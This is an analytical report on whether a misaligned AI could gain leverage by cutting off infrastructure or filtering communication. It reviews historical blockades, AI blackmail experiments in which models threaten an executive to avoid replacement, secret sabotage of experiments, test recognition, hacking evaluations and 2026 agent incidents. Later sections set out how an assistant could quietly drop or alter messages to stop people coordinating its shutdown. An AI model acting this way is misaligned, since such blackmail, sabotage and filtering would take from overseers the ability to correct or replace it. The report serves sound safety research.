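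A challenger that has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 20 by fighting does best by demanding 60 of the 100 at stake. The target would keep 40 by accepting, and could expect 50 minus its losses by fighting. It accepts if its losses would be at least 10, which has a probability of 75%. A stronger challenger that has an 80% chance of winning and would lose only 4 does best by demanding 98. The target then accepts only if its losses would be at least 18, which has a probability of 55%. The stronger challenger's threats fail more often, but it gains more on average because it can still expect 76 from fighting when they fail.

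An AI that could cut off a country with little harm to itself would also be tempted to demand too much. Its threats might succeed more often if it first showed what it could do. In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by troop movements or other displays of force succeeded half the time, compared with one time in eight for threats without them.

Refusing a threat did not always protect the target. Finland refused Stalin's territorial demands in 1939, lost the war that followed and gave up more territory than he had first asked for. The Soviet Union could use soldiers to take what it wanted after its threat failed. An AI without soldiers would have to rely on continued harm from the cut-off.

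### Harm without obedience

Targets do seem more likely to comply when sanctions do them more harm. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its annual output and failed ones 1.6%. They leave Iraq out of these averages because its losses were so extreme. Where the sender demanded a major change, such as the surrender of territory, successful sanctions cost 5.5% and failed ones 0.7%. Successful sanctions lasted about four years on average and failed ones about eight. This is partly because senders lift sanctions once they have won and hate to admit defeat, but a target that holds out also gains time to find other suppliers.

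Schelling observed that the people who suffer may not be the ones who decide. Sanctions succeeded in 28% of cases against autocracies and 47% of cases against democracies. Pape argues that even unpopular rulers can protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the burden onto opponents or powerless groups, and that national pride makes many people willing to endure a lot before they obey foreigners.

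A fall in output doesn't measure how many people died. Estimates of deaths from sanctions have the same problem as studies of internet shutdowns. Governments often sanction countries that are already at war or badly run, and war and bad government can both raise death rates without sanctions.

Estimates of deaths under sanctions can be badly wrong, as they were in Iraq. In 1999 a UNICEF-backed survey suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country under sanctions, and people often quoted a total of half a million extra deaths. Surveys carried out after the government fell in 2003 found no such rise, and demographers who compared the surveys concluded that Iraqi officials had probably tampered with the 1999 one. Governments under sanctions have a reason to exaggerate the deaths, and those imposing sanctions have a reason to understate them.

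### Five cut-offs that ended differently

**Germany, 1914 to 1919.** Before the First World War Germany imported between a quarter and a third of its food, and the British navy stopped most of these imports. Germany drew on neutral neighbours such as the Netherlands and Denmark, and on the parts of eastern Europe it occupied. These supplies dwindled as Britain, and later the United States, pressed the neutrals to sell less. Farming also suffered because the army took men, horses and nitrogen needed for fertiliser. Estimates of civilian deaths range from about 420,000 to 760,000. Germany still fought for more than four years, and stopped when its armies were losing and its sailors and workers were in revolt, partly because of hunger. The Allies kept up the blockade after the armistice, let some food through from March 1919, and lifted it only after Germany had signed the peace treaty.

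Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon stopped the oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined in, and nobody else could supply nearly enough. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China. Japan had enough oil in stock for perhaps two years, or less in wartime, and its leaders concluded that they had to fight before it ran out. In December they attacked the United States, and within months they had seized the Dutch oilfields. The embargo was about as complete as the holder of a chokepoint could hope for, yet it led to war. American submarines later sank so many tankers that little of the captured oil reached Japan.

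In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. It wanted the Western powers to abandon a new currency and their plans for a West German state. The city had food for about 36 days and coal for about 45. Over the next 15 months, American and British aircraft brought in around 2.3 million tons of supplies, mostly coal, or roughly a ton for each resident. West Berliners also bought food in the Soviet sector and the countryside around the city, so the blockade was never complete. The Soviet Union could have stopped the airlift by shooting at the aircraft, but that would have risked a war. It lifted the blockade in May 1949, and the West German state was founded the same month.

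**Iraq, 1990 to 2003.** The United Nations banned almost all trade with Iraq days after it invaded Kuwait. Sanctions didn't make Saddam Hussein withdraw, and a military coalition drove his army out in early 1991. The UN then kept the sanctions to make Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq smuggled oil out through Jordan, Turkey and Syria, and from 1996 the UN let it sell oil to pay for food and medicine, which the government distributed as rations. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but it did so partly in secret and couldn't convince inspectors. American officials had also said that sanctions should stay while Saddam was in power, which left him little reason to cooperate. Sanctions helped to disarm him, but he kept power until the American invasion of 2003.

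**China's rare earths, 2010 and 2025.** In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied ordering a ban. Japan released the captain within weeks, but the shortage had barely begun and Japan was under other pressure too. Japan then invested in Lynas, an Australian mining company, and its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from around 90% to around 60%. In April 2025 China answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. Lynas and an American mine could replace only a little of the supply. China announced much wider controls in October. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend them for a year, while the United States agreed to cut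 a tariff and suspend a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

China's rare earth controls of 2025 come closest to a success for a chokepoint holder. China asked for something its opponent could tolerate giving up, it could resume exports, and its controls did not threaten anyone's food supply. It also made concessions of its own.

### What the targets still had

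In these cases, cutting off supplies often hurt people but seldom made their governments obey. Every target, though, had a government that could ration supplies and negotiate. Each also had its own armed forces or, in Berlin's case, those of its protectors. Most also had someone outside who would sell them supplies or fly supplies in.

Outside help seems to make sanctions easier to withstand. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power came to the target's aid, and less than six when none did. In TIES, 51% of sanctions by several senders succeeded, compared with 31% of those by a single sender, using the strictest definition of success and excluding unknown outcomes. Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey has become cheaper since the West imposed sanctions, and Yalcin and colleagues think this may offset the sanctions' effects.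 If an AI controlled the same systems everywhere, its targets would have no such country to turn to.

Cooperation between senders is an imperfect stand-in for that situation. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successes and failures had the same level of cooperation on average, although successes had markedly more when the demands were ambitious. When many governments condemn a target together, they also isolate it politically, and an AI's threats would lack their authority.

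The cut-offs were also mostly mild. A 3.3% loss of output is a recession, and data from recessions can't show how people would respond to a month-long national blackout, which would be far worse. Iraq is one of the few cases in the data with larger losses, and its government didn't fall. But Iraq was a dictatorship, and democracies might give in sooner, or replace their leaders with people who promised to fight.

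In the severe cases, as in Tigray, those who controlled the chokepoints relied on armed force. Britain kept food out of Germany with hundreds of ships, and American submarines cut off the oil that Japan had captured.

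## Experiments and incidents involving AI systems

A government held the chokepoint in every blockade and sanctions case. Tests of AI systems involve no real chokepoint, but they provide some evidence on whether an AI would use leverage over people and whether it could take and keep control of a system.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In its 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* tests, Anthropic had 16 models from seven developers each play "Alex", an AI agent at a fictional company that could read all the company's emails and send messages without approval. Alex's instructions set a goal, such as serving American interests, but did not tell it to threaten anyone. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace Alex that day with a model that had the opposite goal, and that the same executive was having an affair.

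The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it tried to use the affair to stop the replacement.

| Developer | Models and blackmail rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 96%; Sonnet 3.6, 87%; Sonnet 3.5, 86%; Sonnet 4, 79%; Sonnet 3.7, 65%; Opus 3, 51%; Haiku 3.5, 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 80%; GPT-4.5 Preview, 67%; GPT-4o, 15% |
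| xAI | Grok 3 Beta, 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, 79% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, 9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 0% (12% after a small change to the prompt) |

In tests with different motives, some models behaved harmfully when they faced only replacement, or only a conflict between their goal and the company's plans, but none did when they faced neither. Telling models not to behave this way often failed to stop them.

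Critics call the scenario contrived, and Anthropic largely agrees. Its researchers wrote the emails so that every other option seemed hopeless. Colleagues had failed to change the executive's mind, the board was out of reach, and the likely successors held the same views. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic stressed how much the tests limited the models' choices. Anthropic also found that models generally preferred ethical methods when these were available, and at the time it knew of no cases of such blackmail in real use. The rates therefore measure only how often models chose blackmail over failure, not how often an AI would resort to blackmail in general.

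Although the test is artificial, it is relevant because a scenario in which an AI controls a power grid and learns that its developers will replace it has the same structure. But the model's leverage in the test was a secret about one man, which it could have revealed without harming itself, whereas an AI that blacked out a region might cut off its own data centres. The test also measured only whether a model made the threat, so the results don't show whether the executive would have given in.

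### Newer models may recognise the test

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in these tests, and that Anthropic changed its training data and methods. Teaching the models principles along with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone.

At least some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. The company therefore didn't trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency and chose not to report them in full. In the 2025 experiments, one Claude model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If newer models behave the same way and recognise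 tests more often, they will look safer than they are.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in new scenarios. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Only one of the 11 other models interfered secretly, and it did so once. But nine of the 11 interfered openly, without permission, in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs each.

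Gemini 3.1 Pro also said it suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspecting a test did not make it behave better.

These figures come from a search for failures, and Lynch and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. The sample is also small. If a model never does something in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate still reaches about 16%. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors in one run. In another run, it warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop acting. An AI that overrides its owners to protect investors could also override them to protect a power grid from what it considers a bad decision.

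Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case of attempted coercion outside a laboratory. After a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Only his reputation and a piece of code were at stake.

### What AI systems can break into

Breaking into a computer system is much easier than running it for months while its operators try to take it back. Disrupting it for a few hours falls somewhere in between. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power companies in 2015 disrupted power for only a few hours.

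The best public evidence on what AI can do comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs models to attack them.

| Range | What it simulates | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
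| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, none, then 3 of 10 for the newer version |
| Zero Energy | A company network with much stronger security | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model failed Cooling Tower, a test of attacking industrial equipment, but got stuck among ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

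AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower soon afterwards. Cooling Tower is the official test closest to a real power or water plant, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. However, the network was small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to it. The model also was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The US Department of Energy designed a related tool, Stormbreaker, to help utilities and others find the limits of what AI can do on such tasks, but it is a way of running tests and not a set of results.

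In May, early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still had to direct the models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). By December, this was no longer true for at least some attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest cyber range, which took five months to build, without human help, although AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

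GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per successful attack. At that price, attacks on 1,000 similar networks would cost about $168,000, so money would hardly limit an AI trying to break into many systems. But the test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that their cyber safeguards were switched off, nobody was monitoring the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the test range, Zero Energy, as the office network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it doesn't simulate a power company.

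### Finding flaws and using them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it (using the flaw to make a system do something its owner forbids). Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into a single score and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

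The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

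Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software first, and a single AI is unlikely to remain the only one that has it. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tests as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. So if an AI seized a payment network, engineers trying to retake it would probably have tools only months behind the AI's own, unless it had also cut off the computers that run those tools.

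### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face, coordinated with one another online, and in one of AISI's tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face, called the incident "unprecedented", Ortutay reported for the Associated Press.

Experts disagree about what the incidents show. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also advises OpenAI, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence rather than a case of a super-capable AI going rogue. Both may be right about the cause, but when an AI takes over a system, the owners lose control of it even if the AI has no agenda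 of its own and is only trying to finish an assigned task.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detail on how often this happened. Agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, including 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Those runs resemble the blackmail tests, in which the researchers closed off the honest options. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world.

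The activity went on for about three days before AISI noticed it and stopped everything within an hour. AISI could respond that quickly because it owned the machines. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, told the Associated Press that an AI running on outside hardware could leave its developer with no way to switch it off. The hardware's owner could still switch the AI off after discovering it. An AI that only survives on rented computers is difficult to get rid of, but it doesn't control anything that people depend on.

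### Keeping control against the operators

AI systems have broken into a real company's servers and into well-secured simulated networks with no active defenders. The only evidence of brief disruption comes from a small simulated industrial system, where one model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. None of these tests or incidents involved an AI holding a system for days, let alone months, against operators trying to take it back.

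Better scores on the existing tests wouldn't show that an AI could keep control of a system it had taken, because it would have to switch from attacking to defending. An attacker needs only one route that works, but an AI that held a grid's control rooms would have to block every route open to its engineers, including replacing the computers, disconnecting the lines from remote control and operating switches by hand. Of the 15 or so benchmarks in Epoch AI's review, only one is specifically about defence, and it tests whether a model can write rules for detecting intruders, which is quite different from keeping a system's owners out.

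An AI might not need to break in, because its owners might give it control, as MIRI expects. Some agents already run small operations, such as the profitable office shop that Lynch and colleagues mention, but the shop's owners want it to succeed. The blackmail tests gave models a motive and a secret but no infrastructure, while the cyber ranges gave them a network and instructions to attack it, so neither shows what a model would do with a grid if its operators tried to remove it. A relevant test would give a model control of a simulated grid, tell the operators to replace it, and let both sides act for weeks. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which would at least show whether models can break in while somebody resists.

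Until someone runs such a test, estimates of the danger depend largely on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, before the 2026 results and incidents. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, which include hacking, deception and self-copying, would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. But $100 billion of losses could count as catastrophic, and a long outage could cost that much even if the operators later regained control.

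## Usage data and experiments on AI assistants and human coordination

Many of the people who might want to switch off a misaligned AI already use AI assistants to summarise email, draft replies and arrange meetings. A misaligned assistant could hold back a message, leave a sentence out of a summary or suggest a meeting date that is too late, while phones and the internet kept working. People would have less reason to react to this than to a government shutdown of those services.

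### Why people need to know what others know

People often need common knowledge to act together. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2015) gives the example of a march that millions of people would join, but only if a million others did. Each person needs to hear about the march and to know that the others have heard about it.

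Chwe's *Rational Ritual* shows how easily coordination can fail. Two friends are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when someone they know shouts to them from the pavement. Each would like to get off for a drink, but only if the other does. Both hear the shout, and one sees the other look up. But the friend who looked up may not know that the other heard, so both stay on the bus.

Whether people can coordinate also depends on who talks to whom. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1996) models people who tell their contacts in a social network how many participants they would need before joining in. Suppose Anna, Ben, Carl and Dina will each protest only if at least three of them do. If they are linked in a square, Anna talks only to Ben and Dina, so she knows that three people, including herself, are willing. But Ben doesn't talk to Dina, and Anna doesn't know whether Carl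 is willing. If Carl isn't, Ben knows of only two willing people and will stay at home, so Anna can't count on him. Everyone reasons like this, so nobody protests.

Now suppose Anna, Ben and Carl all talk to each other, and Dina talks only to Carl. There are still four links, but Anna, Ben and Carl each know that the other two are willing and that those two know this about each other, so they protest. An assistant that lost the messages between Anna and Ben would prevent the protest. In real life Carl could pass the messages on, but the model doesn't allow this.

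People can all receive the same information without it becoming common knowledge. Chwe describes an experiment by Eric Arias in a Mexican village, where a radio-style soap opera about violence against women had no significant effect on people who heard it at home on a CD player. It changed attitudes when villagers heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a meeting, where they knew others were listening too. Reading a private news summary from an AI assistant is more like listening at home, even if the summary is honest.

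Unreliable messages can also keep people from acting together. Suppose eight officials plan a joint vote to replace an AI, and each will take the risk only if there is a better than even chance that the other seven have all seen the plan. If one message in ten goes missing, that chance is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Officials who know this will hold back even if they received the plan. They could solve the problem by phoning each other if they trusted the phones.

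### A few assistants with a billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures aren't comparable, because the monthly count includes people who open Gemini only once a month.

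Most other use goes to Anthropic's Claude. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports shares from two market research firms, Similarweb and Sensor Tower. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published estimates of business use in December 2025, which are now a year old.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to generative AI websites, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 91.4% |
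| AI assistant apps, end of May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 84.4% |
| Business use of language models, late 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 27% | 21% | 40% | 88% |

The website figures leave out mobile apps, and Gemini's billion users don't include people who use it only inside Gmail or Google's search engine.

If one assistant handled all messages for one in seven people, it would handle at least one end of about 27% of messages between random pairs of people, since 1 − (6/7)² ≈ 0.27. About 79% of random groups of ten would include at least one of its users. Real coverage is lower, because many people use ChatGPT only to ask questions and never connect it to their email. But colleagues aren't random pairs, and if a ministry buys one assistant for all its staff, that assistant could handle nearly every message inside the ministry.

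Assistants are also doing more on their users' behalf. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents inside ChatGPT that remember context and keep working over time, along with its own software for documents, slides and spreadsheets. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that people can now use ChatGPT in meetings and in the workplace chat services Slack and Teams, and that firms can set up specialist agents for accounting, marketing or legal work. 林 notes that Gemini can carry out tasks across more than 40 apps on Android phones, and the research firm Sacra mentions grocery orders through ChatGPT.

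Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the agents that act inside such software, and the nearest figures are for customers. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported that Gemini Enterprise, a product for companies, sold more than 8 million paid seats in its first four months. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. Neither figure measures how often agents send messages without anyone checking them.

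It also matters whether the assistant's maker runs the communication channel. Someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise an email can still open the original. Google runs both Gmail and the assistant inside it, so a misaligned Gemini with enough access might be able to change what the user sees when they open the message. OpenAI's move into shared documents could put its assistants in a similar position.

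### Talking people out of it

An assistant that can't hide a plan might still persuade people not to join it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

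The AI systems moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than the control chat did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points and random members of the public by 4.7. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said raised their effect only to 9.7 points.

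The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were wrong.

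When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a level too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

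One conversation therefore wouldn't keep people from organising for years. But an assistant can return to a subject every day, which these experiments didn't test. The participants had also volunteered to talk to a stranger about policy. To stop a group from acting, an assistant would have to change what the members believe about each other. For example, it could suggest that a colleague has lost interest, but the others can check that by asking the colleague.

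### What happens when the assistant goes away

People who rely on an assistant may get worse at working without it. In a study of Polish clinics published in 2025, doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. The study wasn't randomised, and the clinics had become busier. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, those who practised maths with a chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam where neither group had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

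These studies cover medical and mathematical skills. Coordinating with other people takes different skills, such as knowing whom to call and whom to believe. It would be reasonable to expect some loss of those skills too, but there is little direct evidence of it.

Italy provides a test of what happens when people suddenly lose an AI assistant. On 31 March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. They first estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools for getting around the block. A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found more mixed effects. Experienced programmers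 became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work.

ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so the case is weak evidence about offices whose agents now manage calendars and answer email. Brief outages have had measurable effects in some fields. For example, another group of researchers found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down. But people can easily see outages and bans and switch to something else. They would have no such signal if an assistant kept working but left out information.

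### Selective filtering in China

The nearest observed case of selective filtering is Chinese censorship. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. They downloaded the posts before censors could reach them, then later checked which were still online. About 13% had disappeared.

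They then looked at 87 bursts of discussion and the event behind each one. When an event could bring people together outside the government's control, such as a protest or the arrest of a known organiser, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. In bursts about government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower than usual. Censors were no more likely to delete posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders than other posts.

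The censors tried to remove all posts about these events, including calls to protest and posts that supported the government. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in one province. Censors deleted many of the posts about it, although the rumour had nothing to do with politics. They also deleted local website posts that praised an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) quotes King and colleagues' summary of the result: "The Chinese people are individually free but collectively in chains."

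*Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014) reports a randomised follow-up experiment that supported the original result. The researchers posted their own texts on Chinese sites and tracked which ones the censors removed. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examines the claim that censors tolerate criticism, and suggests that some criticism survived because the government had invited comments on the policies being criticised. That matters for how free individual Chinese critics are, but less for whether a filter can target collective action.

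It is harder to say whether the filter worked. A Chinese sociologist estimated that the country had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010, or nearly 500 a day, so it didn't stop people gathering. It may have helped keep local protests from joining up, but so may China's large police force and its arrests of organisers. Chinese users also know about the censorship. Deleted pages often carry a notice, and people get round banned words with others that sound or look similar.

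An AI assistant would have some advantages over these censors. China needed hundreds of thousands of people to watch and steer public discussion. An assistant already reads the messages its users give it, including private ones, and it wouldn't have to leave a notice.

### Noticing the interference

Once people suspect an assistant, they can easily work around it by meeting, telephoning or reading the original messages themselves. They can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Such models are some months behind the best, but they can summarise email perfectly well. Working around an assistant takes far less time than working around a lost payment system or chip factory, so nearly all of the delay is the time people take to notice the problem.

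The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to a tool for getting around censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites until the researchers encouraged them to. So people may ignore a workaround they already have, at least for a while, if they don't know what they are missing.

Officials can also miss AI errors that nobody intended. English police banned Israeli fans from a football match in 2025, and their evidence included an earlier match that Microsoft's assistant Copilot had invented. The police admitted that Copilot was the source only after Members of Parliament had questioned them, and the chief constable left his post in January 2026.

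However, a filter becomes easier to notice as it blocks more. Suppose two colleagues compare notes on five messages a week about replacing the AI. If the assistant drops a fifth of such messages, they have a 67% chance of finding a missing one in the first week (1 − 0.8⁵). If it drops one in a hundred, the chance is about 5% a week and reaches 50% after about 14 weeks, but a filter that drops so few messages would hardly slow them down. They might also blame a lost message on a spam folder, so an assistant could drop more messages undetected than this calculation suggests. Altered translations would be even harder to catch, because often neither side can read the other's language.

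A filter would also have to work across rival assistants. If one person uses Gemini and another uses ChatGPT, both companies' models would have to hide the same plan, or one would expose the other. People could also ask a second assistant to check the first, though this wouldn't help if the models shared a fault or a common interest in avoiding replacement.

No study has yet measured an AI assistant blocking coordination on a large scale. Researchers could start with a smaller experiment in which groups have to agree on a joint action through an assistant that secretly delays or rewrites some of their messages. They could measure how often the groups fail and how long they take to realise why.

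The size of the group matters too. A million strangers can't plan a march in one room, so they depend heavily on whatever spreads the news. But when Chwe and his colleagues surveyed 876 people who took part in a 2006 Los Angeles march of about half a million, only 19% had heard about it through the internet. Switching off an AI that runs a company's systems may take only a few dozen managers and engineers, who can meet in person. An international agreement to halt AI development would be more exposed to AI interference, because officials in many countries would have to exchange drafts for months, often using assistants to summarise and translate them.
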